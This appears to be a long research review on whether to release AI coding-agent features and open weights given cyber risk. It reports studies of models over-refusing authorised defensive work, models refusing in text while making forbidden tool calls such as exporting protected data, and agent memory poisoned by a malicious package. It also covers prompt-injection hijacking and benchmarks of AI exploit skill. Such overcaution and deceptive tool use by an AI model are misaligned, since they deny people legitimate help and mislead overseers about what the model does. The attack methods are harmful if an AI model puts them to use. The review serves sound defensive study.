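Supporters of wide release have some historical precedent. In *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a 2026 commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Aybars Tuncdogan recalls similar fears in the 2000s about Metasploit and other tools that automate parts of hacking. Attackers used these tools, but so did serious defenders, and they became a normal part of security testing. Tuncdogan expects AI tools to spread in the same way after a dangerous transition. Tuncdogan still recommends that Britain use commercial tools for much of its work, and domestic or open-source ones where depending on a supplier's prices, safety rules or export controls would be a strategic risk.

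### The marginal-risk argument

The best-known version of the argument is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and co-authors. They accepted that a developer cannot withdraw open weights or reliably monitor their use. But they argued that anyone who calls open models dangerous should show how much the models add to what people can already do with closed models or older technology.

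Kapoor and co-authors' method has six steps. The assessor identifies the threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The assessor then presents evidence of the marginal risk, estimates how easily defenders could respond to it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and co-authors applied the method to earlier studies of cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse, they found too little research to establish the marginal risk.

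That finding was about missing evidence, which is not evidence of low risk, and some of the missing evidence now exists. The code of a Firefox security fix can become public before the update reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested whether an open-weight model could take advantage of this delay. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. An attack through an unknown browser flaw can sell for between a few hundred thousand dollars and several million, according to RUSI. The flaws in the test were public and would soon be useless, so attacks using them would be worth less, but many more criminals can afford $1,000.

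The argument that attackers will find a substitute is also incomplete, because defenders can use the same substitute. Suppose a developer withholds a new agent feature for six months. To use invented numbers, the feature would let attackers steal an extra $10 million a month and would save defenders $6 million a month.

| What people can get from an open model instead | Theft prevented by withholding | Savings lost by withholding |
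|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60 million | $36 million |
| 90% of the benefit, for attackers and defenders alike | $6 million | $3.6 million |
| 90% of the benefit for attackers, 30% for defenders | $6 million | $25.2 million |

A good substitute makes the decision matter less, but if attackers and defenders can use it equally well, withholding the feature is still the better choice in this example. Withholding becomes a mistake only when defenders find it harder to switch than attackers do. Supporters of wide release therefore need to show that restrictions stop defenders and that attackers have an alternative.

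### How often models refuse defensive work

The largest set of evidence on refusals comes from a contest in which American student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 requests that the students made to AI models. They counted every request as legitimate because the contest had authorised the work. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, and they refused most often on some of the most important tasks. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system (closing off its weak points) and 34.3% of those about malicious software, but none of those about reading logs.

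Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. They also refused students who explained that they were authorised more often than those who did not (21.8% against 11.6%). When the researchers removed these explanations, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the explanation itself made the models more likely to refuse. Campbell and colleagues think the models may have learned to associate such claims with people trying to trick them. This would be a particular problem for a security agent whose standing instructions describe it as authorised, because there may be no person available to rephrase a refused request.

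These figures are for models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with vague answers counted as refusals. TechInformed, a technology publication, describes a May 2026 paper that tested eight leading models as agents on attacks against web applications. Six almost never refused, and only GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused to a meaningful extent. Over-refusal therefore depends heavily on the model and the task. Some of it is now also deliberate. OpenAI set up the standard version of GPT-6 Astra to decline nearly all requests for a demonstration that a flaw can be exploited.

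Refusals have also hindered defenders during a real attack. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. The team first sent the logs to leading commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable, but safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own computers and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company.

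Hugging Face added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. That is feasible for a company that specialises in AI and owns suitable hardware. A small hospital would probably have had no working substitute, a situation close to the last row of the table above.

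Better filters could solve part of this problem without wide release, but researchers disagree about what a filter should look at. Campbell and colleagues want models to take account of a user's purpose and authority. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging the technical content of a request instead of the stated intent, using five criteria: how much the request contributes to an attack, how much harm could follow, how difficult the work is, how much it helps defence, and how often legitimate users ask for it. Content is harder to fake than a claim to be a defender. But an attacker and a defender may need the same content, and the developer then still has to decide whether it would rather risk helping the attacker or refusing the defender.

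### How far open-weight models lag

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, does this for general ability, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) is a more recent comparison. For hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) own tests, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses Epoch's index of cyber ability.

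| Estimate | Date | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Open models may be further behind in general than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, estimated the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Perhaps the results differ because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. On cyber tasks, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026. AISI also found that open models could be much cheaper to run. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2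 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

On these numbers, restricting a new hacking ability might delay determined attackers by about half a year. Supporters of wide release think that delay is too short to justify refusing honest users for months, while those who favor early access for defenders see it as time to repair the most important software.

An open model that is only months behind can also be much less capable. NIST, the US standards agency, published joint British and American tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in July. On a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The substitution argument is therefore strong for abilities that closed models have had for a year, but weak for those that appeared last month.

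Developers also may not keep releasing open-weight models that can substitute for restricted closed ones. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cyber risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. AsiaOne reports that in October China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of AI tools for finding flaws. If such rules covered published weights, open-weight models could fall further behind closed ones on cyber tasks, and restrictions on closed models would achieve more.

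### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking skill

In October 2026 Moonshot tried to make an open-weight model less useful to attackers without making it worse at programming. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, it noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily with further training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the increase to security material in its general training data and security exercises in later training. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

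Moonshot then gave the models recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. Each model had three attempts to turn a flaw into a working attack. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
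| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal reduced K3.1 Pro's gain over K3 by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the 57.2 points it would otherwise have gained. Most of the new hacking ability evidently came with general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A model that understands how a large program works, and can keep trying after many failures, needs little special instruction to break it. The effect might look larger on a harder test, since a score of 90.5% is already close to the maximum.

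The comparison covered only attack skills, so it cannot establish that defensive skills survived. Moonshot would have to test both versions on repairing flaws or analysing break-ins to find out. Some loss seems likely, because defenders also learn from security material. The result suggests that filtering data can weaken attack skills slightly but is unlikely to produce a model that is excellent at programming and incapable of hacking.

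Moonshot justifies the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models. It does not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it says K3.1 Pro trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. Those models are an awkward baseline because they come with monitoring and filters that nobody can impose on a downloaded copy. DeepSeek's model is a better comparison because it was also open and scored higher on the same test. Compared with that model, K3.1 Pro added little risk, though judging each open release against the last has the "slippery slope" problem.

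Since Moonshot published the weights in November, anyone can test the released model's hacking ability. But outsiders can't check how much the filtering affected that ability, because the unfiltered version remains private.

### Releases that nobody can reverse

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a hosted model can restrict it the same day. AISI points out that once weights are public, the developer permanently loses the power to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. People with the weights can also often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In the joint tests that NIST published, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

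Organisations with weak defences have the most to lose. According to TechInformed, the agencies judged that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once someone had directed it and given it a way in. AISI's simulated networks have no staff defending them, so the result may not apply to a well-run bank, but it describes many small companies fairly well. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk, told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The Firefox test supports the same conclusion, because even a published fix can help attackers until users install it.

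Supporters of wide release can fairly reply that permanence also helps defenders. A hosted model's filters can block a defender's urgent work, as they did for Hugging Face, and the supplier can later tighten its rules or withdraw the model. Nobody can take away a model the defender has downloaded. Developers can also stage a release. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps for nearly two weeks before publishing the weights, and Z.ai's delay served a similar purpose. Two weeks is long enough to notice obvious misuse but far too short for hospitals to prepare.

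Advocates of wide release have a less convincing reply about weak organisations, such as hospitals. They can fairly point out that these organisations already face attackers with open models, and that denying the organisations a better agent will not help them. That is a reason to give hospitals the agent, but not to publish a stronger model than attackers already have, because a hospital may need a year to benefit from it and an attacker only an afternoon.

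Some advocates of open models are reconsidering. Nathan Lambert wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) after researchers disclosed critical flaws in PHP, GitLab and other widely used software in October. He saw this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI "started to materialize", but he also saw the strain on emergency responders as "the system working". Neither view settles the debate over open weights, because a list of disclosed flaws does not show which models attackers used.

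### Releasing the coding agent's features

On this view, the developer of the coding agent should offer network access, lasting memory and long unsupervised runs to every customer, without identity checks. These features are all widely available. Moonshot ran most of its tests of K3.1 Pro inside Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, so an attacker can evidently combine one company's model with another's software. Withholding a feature from the coding agent would inconvenience its customers but barely hinder a criminal.

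The developer can check this reasoning before relying on it by giving the best open-weight model the same three features and comparing the two agents on the same security tasks. Where they perform about equally, refusing customers access protects nobody. But where the developer's agent is far ahead, attackers have no equal substitute yet, and the developer would need to show that defenders gain enough from immediate release to justify the risk.

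Offering a feature on the developer's own servers is also much safer than publishing the model's weights, because the developer can monitor its use and switch it off. The developer can therefore release features widely while keeping the model private, and most objections about the permanence of a release do not apply.

The case for wide release is weakest where the threat is prompt injection. Hijacking an agent that already has a customer's files and passwords gives a criminal access that a model on his own computer would not, so restrictions that keep outsiders from hijacking the agent do hinder attackers. The developer should keep the sandbox and approval requests on by default and let customers change them for a particular job. Its filters should also let a customer who has just suffered a break-in give the agent the attacker's commands and ask what those commands did.

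## What tool access adds to attack and defence

People who hold any of the four views need to know whether a new tool helps attackers or defenders more. Researchers can test this by keeping the model fixed, changing its tools or scaffold, and comparing how well the resulting agents attack and defend. Most researchers have measured attack or defence, but not both on the same software.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and classed 60 of 113 applied systems (53.1%) as offensive or dual use. This figure is a rough starting point, because it reflects what researchers have chosen to build and counts a system that can barely scan a website the same as one that can break into a company. The total also includes programs that search for software flaws, which defenders need as much as attackers do.

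Shahriar and colleagues also claim that agents get their offensive power from the scaffold rather than the model. They rely mainly on two studies, one of agents working as a team and one of an agent called ARTEMIS, but those studies support a more limited conclusion.

### One model in different scaffolds

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, had GPT-4 try to exploit 14 real web software flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. In their scaffold, a planning agent explores the site, a manager decides which of six specialists to call, and the specialists carry out the attacks. Each has a browser, a terminal and a few reference documents.

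The team of agents succeeded in 18% of single attempts, 4.3 times the rate of one GPT-4 agent. With five attempts at each flaw, the team exploited 42% of the flaws, twice as many as the single agent. Removing the documents roughly halved the single-attempt rate, as did replacing the specialists with one general hacking agent. When Zhu and colleagues removed the hierarchy and called specialists at random, the rate fell by a factor of 13.

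The survey quotes that last figure, but it rests on very few successes. Five attempts at each of 14 flaws make 70 attempts. An 18% success rate is about 13 successes, so a thirteenfold fall leaves one. By the same arithmetic, the lone agent had about three, so adding specialists without coordinating them seems not to have helped. The model also mattered, because the full scaffold exploited none of the flaws when Zhu and colleagues ran it with either of two open-weight models.

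In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals to look for weaknesses in a live university network of about 8,000 machines, and gave several AI agents the same task. One of these, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor that creates and directs other agents, and a separate step that checks their findings. Three of the agents tested ran GPT-5 in different scaffolds. Findings scored higher if they were serious and technically difficult.

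| Scaffold running GPT-5 | Findings submitted | Share that were valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS scored 2.7 times as high as CyAgent when both used the same model, but it also worked for much longer. Codex stopped within 20 minutes and CyAgent within two hours, while Lin and colleagues counted ten hours of ARTEMIS's work. The scaffold helps an agent stay on a task by keeping notes and summarising progress, so Lin and colleagues cannot separate the effect of better tools from that of more time.

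The advantage disappeared on smaller problems. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They think ARTEMIS adds no security knowledge and mainly helps a model plan its work across a large network. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Claude Code, a general-purpose scaffold, solved 19 of 30 web puzzles and did about as well as scaffolds designed for hacking. An attacker with a small target may therefore gain little from a specialised scaffold.

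Shahriar and colleagues write that ARTEMIS came second overall and cost about $18 an hour, but the original paper reports these results for two different versions. The $18 version, which is the one in the table, came seventh. The version that came second used several companies' models and cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional tester.

Individual tools mattered in some cases. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw through a graphical web page that ARTEMIS could not operate properly. A browser tool would probably have let ARTEMIS find it too. ARTEMIS used the command line to get into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load its page.

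The study is a better guide to defensive testing than to crime, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. A hired tester, unlike a criminal, can expect that cooperation. The staff also repaired every flaw that the study found, so the university benefited from an agent with entirely offensive skills.

### Attack and repair on the same software

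Comparing attack and defence directly requires scoring both on the same flaws. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 flaws from 25 real systems. Each flaw had earned its finder a reward of between $10 and $30,485, and each is used for three tasks. In Detect, the agent must find an unknown flaw and demonstrate it. In Exploit, it gets a description of the flaw and must write a working attack. In Patch, it gets a description and must repair the code so that a known attack fails and the program still works.

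Models from two of the families ran both in a plain scaffold, which only sends commands to a terminal, and in a commercial coding agent with its own tools for reading and editing files. Every agent had up to three attempts at each task.

| Model and scaffold | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, plain terminal | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| o3, Codex CLI | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, plain terminal | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |
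| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Code | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |

With the coding tools, o3 gained 55 percentage points on repair and 10 on attack, while Claude gained 27.5 on repair and lost 10 on attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that file-editing tools suit repair, which consists of editing files, but may needlessly complicate writing an attack.

This is the best evidence that a particular kind of tool favours defenders, but other things changed along with the tools. The plain agents could call the model only 50 times and had tight limits on how much text they could handle. Claude used its extended "thinking" mode only in the plain scaffold. Codex CLI with o3 also refused on safety grounds in 14.1% of cases, compared with 0.37% for the plain version, which may have lowered its attack score. Only a very large distortion would reverse the result for o3, though, because the two gains differ by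 45 points.

A high repair rate does not by itself make a system safe. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker needs only one working flaw, while the defender has to deal with all of them. A calculation with o3's scores shows how much this matters. Suppose a program has ten flaws, the attacker knows about all ten, and the defender knows about *k* of them and installs any repairs before the attack. Let *r* be the chance of repairing a known flaw and *e* the chance of exploiting an unrepaired one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one successful attack is 1 − (1 − (1 − *r*)*e*)ᵏ(1 − *e*)¹⁰⁻ᵏ.

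| | Both sides use the plain terminal | Both sides use Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Defender knows about all ten flaws | 94% | 39% |
| Defender knows about five | 98% | 97% |

Giving both sides the better tools helps the defender greatly in the top row and hardly at all in the bottom row. Repair tools are therefore much more useful to a defender who can also find the flaws. Finding flaws was the agents' weakest task in BountyBench, but today's models do it far more reliably than o3 did, so defenders who use them should move towards the top row.

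#### Later benchmarks

Most of the 2026 benchmarks cover only attack or only defence. The original *ExploitGym* (2026) had 898 tasks, all on attack, and OpenAI used a later version to test GPT-6 Astra. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues test only defence, with 250 tasks in which an agent must audit a program and repair it. The agent is not told what kind of weakness to look for, where it is, or how many places need fixing. This is much closer to a maintainer's job than BountyBench's Patch task, which describes the flaw in advance.

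Some repair scores are also less impressive than they look. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 repair tasks in an older test, SEC-bench, with a budget of at most $5 each. But the flaws were public, so the model may have remembered the developers' patches. SEC-bench also checked each repair against a single known trigger, so a patch could pass by suppressing that one crash without fixing the underlying mistake. BountyBench's repair scores have a similar weakness, although its checks also test whether the program still works.

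EVMbench is closer to a true successor because it covers detection, repair and attack. OpenAI released it in February 2026 with the crypto investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec. It uses 120 flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The best agent detected 45.6% of the flaws and exploited 72.2% of a selected subset, so its makers concluded that finding flaws was the main difficulty.

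*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) repeated the detection and attack tests with more combinations of model and scaffold. An open-source scaffold beat the AI companies' own in five of six comparisons, by 1.7 to 5 percentage points. The effect was small compared with BountyBench's, perhaps because all three scaffolds were full coding agents with similar tools.

Peng and colleagues then tested the agents on 22 real thefts that happened after all the models were released. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but none of the five agents completed an attack in 110 attempts. The drop from 72.2% is partly because the task was harder. The agents had to collect the blockchain data, prepare the funds and make a profit without hints. In this test, the agents were more useful to a developer, who can start fixing a flaw once it is located, than to an unskilled thief, who needs the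 whole attack, though a skilled thief could complete the attack alone. The models also date from February 2026 or earlier, and OpenAI's tests of Astra suggest that this failure to complete attacks will not last.

Peng and colleagues left out repair because EVMbench's results suggested that repair is hard mostly because the flaw is hard to find. This was reasonable for their purpose, but their scaffold comparison therefore covers what attackers do and only part of what defenders do. According to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), existing benchmarks also omit attack steps such as combining several exploits, and defensive steps such as tracing a problem to its root cause.

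### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which held its final in August 2025, tested whether complete systems could defend software without human help. Teams combined language models with other software to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source code. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the teams found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and repaired 43 (61%). A repair took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152.

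DARPA's results page gives higher figures, with 86% of planted flaws found and 68% repaired. The same counts out of 63 flaws would produce those percentages, so the two accounts may differ only in how many planted flaws they include. Both show a large improvement on the semifinal a year earlier, when teams found 37% and repaired 25%, according to the results page.

Of the 18 unplanted flaws the contest turned up, 12 were in Java programs and six were in C programs, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. All 11 repairs were for the Java programs, according to DARPA's slides. The systems therefore found real flaws in C programs but fixed none of them, and much of the world's most important software is written in C. With further prize money on offer, the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, by the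 following March, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

These are strong results for defence, but we cannot tell from them how much the tools contributed, because both the models and the software around them improved between the semifinal and the final, and no team had to enter a model without that software for comparison. The contest also did not score full attacks. DARPA saw signs that a system that has found a flaw itself may be able to patch it where other automatic methods struggle. If so, taking away an agent's ability to find flaws could also make it worse at repairing them.

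AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) shows that attackers can turn popular agents against the people using them for defence.

### Refusals in text and in tool calls

Tools can also help a malicious user by weakening a safeguard. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and have mostly tested this by reading the models' replies. But an agent can do harm through a tool call, the structured command a model produces to operate a tool, regardless of its reply to the user.

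Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models mock tools from fields such as medicine, finance and computer administration, then asked them to do forbidden things. All six sometimes refused in text but made the forbidden tool call anyway. In one case, a model replied that it had to follow data protection rules while it called tools to fetch and export the protected data. Cartagena and Teixeira counted 219 such cases even when the standing instructions told the models to check that each action was authorised.

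The share of text refusals that came with a forbidden tool call depended heavily on the model and its instructions. When the instructions encouraged tool use, the share was 79.3% for GPT-5.2 and 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the safety instructions, it ranged from 1% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. Claude did better largely because it used tools less. With neutral instructions, it made no tool call in 74% of cases, but when it did use tools, it was about as unsafe as the other models.

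Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open-weight models matched requests, once in an ordinary chat and once with tools available. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The wording also differed, because the version with tools named the tool to use. Cartagena and Teixeira tested whether naming the tool mattered by also giving requests that described only a goal, and five of their six models behaved much the same either way.

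Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals in chat, and found that it was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Artificially restoring the pattern prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. The weaker pattern is therefore part of the explanation, and a monitor could use it as a warning. Strengthening the pattern is a poor fix, however, because it makes the agent less useful.

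Neither study measured hacking skill, and most of the forbidden actions involved private records. But Lin and colleagues saw a similar effect in a real security task. Claude Code refused to test the university's network, while ARTEMIS, which used the same Claude model among others, had no refusals. A scaffold can also increase refusals, as Codex CLI did in BountyBench. A developer that measures refusals in a chat window therefore learns little about how often its agent will refuse.

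Blocking a forbidden tool call outside the model works better than relying on the model to refuse. Cartagena and Teixeira added software that checked each call against fixed rules and stopped the forbidden ones. The models still attempted such calls about as often, but their replies contained much less private data. This supports limiting what an agent can do, at least where someone can specify the forbidden calls in advance.

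### Tools for biological research

In biology and chemistry, tools can extend an agent's work from text to physical experiments. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) mentions ChemCrow, which connects a language model to expert chemistry software; Coscientist, which designs and runs reactions; and CRISPR-GPT, which helps design experiments that a laboratory can then check.

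Search, design and laboratory tools help at different stages. Search tools help an agent find and combine published work, which probably explains part of ChatGPT agent's better score on SecureBio's hard literature questions. Design tools propose something new, such as a molecule with a desired property. Laboratory tools then test whether the proposal works. Testing matters because models are poor judges of their own proposals. ChemCrow's developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones.

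Language models did not significantly help participants in the laboratory trial described earlier, but an agent that operates laboratory equipment could help an attacker more than text alone would. It might equally help someone developing a vaccine, and none of these systems comes with a measurement of how much it would help each side.

Measuring what tool access adds to attack and defence would be much harder in biology than in software. A security researcher can let an agent attack a copy of a web server, have it write a fix, and run the attack again within a day. Nobody can safely do the equivalent with a dangerous virus, so researchers test substitutes such as written protocols or harmless organisms. These may leave out the step at which a real attempt would fail.

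Defenders can also distribute a software fix faster than a vaccine or drug. Once a maintainer has fixed a flaw, copying the patch takes almost no effort, and every computer that installs it is protected against that flaw. A vaccine or drug takes time to develop, test and manufacture, and then has to reach people one at a time. A tool that speeds up design equally for both sides may still favour the attacker in biology, because the defender's slowest steps come after design. The evidence that coding tools favour repair is therefore no reason to expect biological tools to favour defence.

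### Which tools favour which side

For software, the strongest evidence is for tools that read and edit code, and it favours defenders. Scaffolds that coordinate several agents improved attacks in the studies by Zhu and Lin, but neither study tested whether they also improve repair. Defenders can use these scaffolds for authorised testing, so the attack results alone do not show that criminals gain more. Weakening refusals more clearly favours attackers, because it helps people with harmful requests and does little for defenders except when it prevents a mistaken refusal.

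None of these comparisons isolates the effect of network access, which the coding agent's developer is deciding whether to allow. ARTEMIS needed a network to reach its targets, while EVMbench kept its agents offline, and nobody ran the same agent on the same tasks with and without network access.

The developer could run the missing test itself. It would run the same model on a set of recent flaws in software it is allowed to attack, once with the network open and once with it closed, keeping the time and budget the same. It would score how well the model finds, exploits and repairs each flaw, with checks strict enough to reject partial repairs. If opening the network raised successful repairs from 60% to 65% and successful attacks from 40% to 60%, the developer would have a good reason to offer saved documentation and packages instead of open network access. It could then run the test again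 to see how much of the gain in repairs remains.

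## What persistent memory adds to attack and defence

Researchers have tested memory, the coding agent developer's second decision, more directly than network access. A few have run the same agent on the same security tasks with and without memory, and found that memory helps with both attack and repair. Others have found that stored text can change an agent's later actions in ways its user never wanted, sometimes without an attacker.

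### How agent memory works

A language model retains nothing between sessions, so the scaffold has to save text and later put it back in the model's context.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to choose what goes into memory. In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model calls a memory tool. In systems such as Mem0, a separate program follows the conversation and decides what to save. Assistants mostly save facts about the user, preferences and instructions. Security agents also save reports, candidate patches and the results of earlier analysis.

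Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep memory in plain text files, as *Bad Memory* (2026) describes. The scaffold loads the files when a session starts, and the agent can edit them. Other systems keep short entries in a searchable database.

Retrieval determines which entries the model receives in a later session. ChatGPT gives the model every stored memory. Mem0 selects the entries closest in meaning to the user's request, and some systems use a second model to choose. Including every entry avoids missing a useful one, but it exposes each task to all stored memories.

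Both the user and the agent can change the agent's memory. Outsiders usually have no direct access, but text from a web page or document may end up in memory if the agent reads it. Software on the same computer can also alter the memory files. In a demonstration by Cisco, a malicious software package changed Claude Code's memory files and one of its settings, and the changes lasted across projects, sessions and restarts.

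### What each side would want to remember

A defender looks after the same network for years and builds up knowledge of it. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* that a monitoring agent with memory can connect events and extend its search to related users and machines. A failed login means little by itself, but it matters more if the agent remembers that the same account copied an unusual number of files the week before.

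Memory can also give people a record to check. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes a system that turns alerts and supporting evidence into an account of the incident for an analyst to review. For an audit, the organisation would need a copy of the record that the agent cannot edit.

An attacker needs to retain what it learns, because a long break-in may depend on a password found days earlier or on knowing which approaches have already failed. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) reports that attack agents without a lasting, structured record often lose track of their aim on long tasks. The paper's own system, which keeps such a record, succeeded in 88.2% of tasks, compared with 44.1% for the best competing system. But the systems also differed in other ways, so memory may explain only part of the gap.

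Less of what an attacker learns carries over to the next target. Knowing the layout of one company's network is useless against another company, although a general lesson about a type of flaw may still apply.

### The same agent with and without memory

Three studies come close to a fair test of what memory adds. *Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that finds and exploits flaws and remembers patterns, strategies and commands from earlier tasks. *Learning from Repair Experience* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoRepair, a repair agent that saves lessons from its successes and failures. *MemRepair* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of another repair agent with its memory on and off.

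| System and model | Task | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-RedTeam, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Exploit known flaws (BountyBench) | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Co-RedTeam, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Find unknown flaws (BountyBench) | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Co-RedTeam, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reproduce known flaws (CyberGym) | 22.6% | 31.5% |
| EvoRepair, GPT-5-mini | Repair flaws (PatchEval) | 84.3% | 93.5% |
| EvoRepair, GPT-5-mini | Repair flaws (SEC-bench) | 77.5% | 87.0% |
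| MemRepair, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Repair flaws (SEC-bench) | 36.0% | 58.0% |

Memory helped in every row of the table, but the models and tasks differ too much to tell whether attackers or defenders gain more. Some of the gains are also small in absolute terms. On BountyBench, the number of flaws found rose from three to five out of 40. The size of the gain also depends on the model. On SEC-bench's 200 flaws, EvoRepair's memory raised the number of repairs from 94 to 170 with Qwen3.5-Plus, but only from 127 to 131 with DeepSeek-V3.1.

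The "memory" in these studies also covers more than what a coding agent learns from one customer. Co-RedTeam started with entries from security databases and human experts, and the version without memory lost those as well as what it would have learned from experience. To test the effect of experience alone, He and colleagues also started the agent with an empty memory and let it learn as it worked through CyberGym. Experience alone helped, since this agent gradually caught up with the versions that started with entries, while the agent without memory stopped improving early.

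MemRepair also has a library of 14,063 past fixes by human programmers, which alone raised its success rate from 36% to 42%, while its own records of how failed repairs became successful ones raised it to 50.5%. EvoRepair could try each unsolved flaw up to 15 times with notes on its earlier attempts, so some of its gain comes from retrying the same problem, which would also benefit a maintainer.

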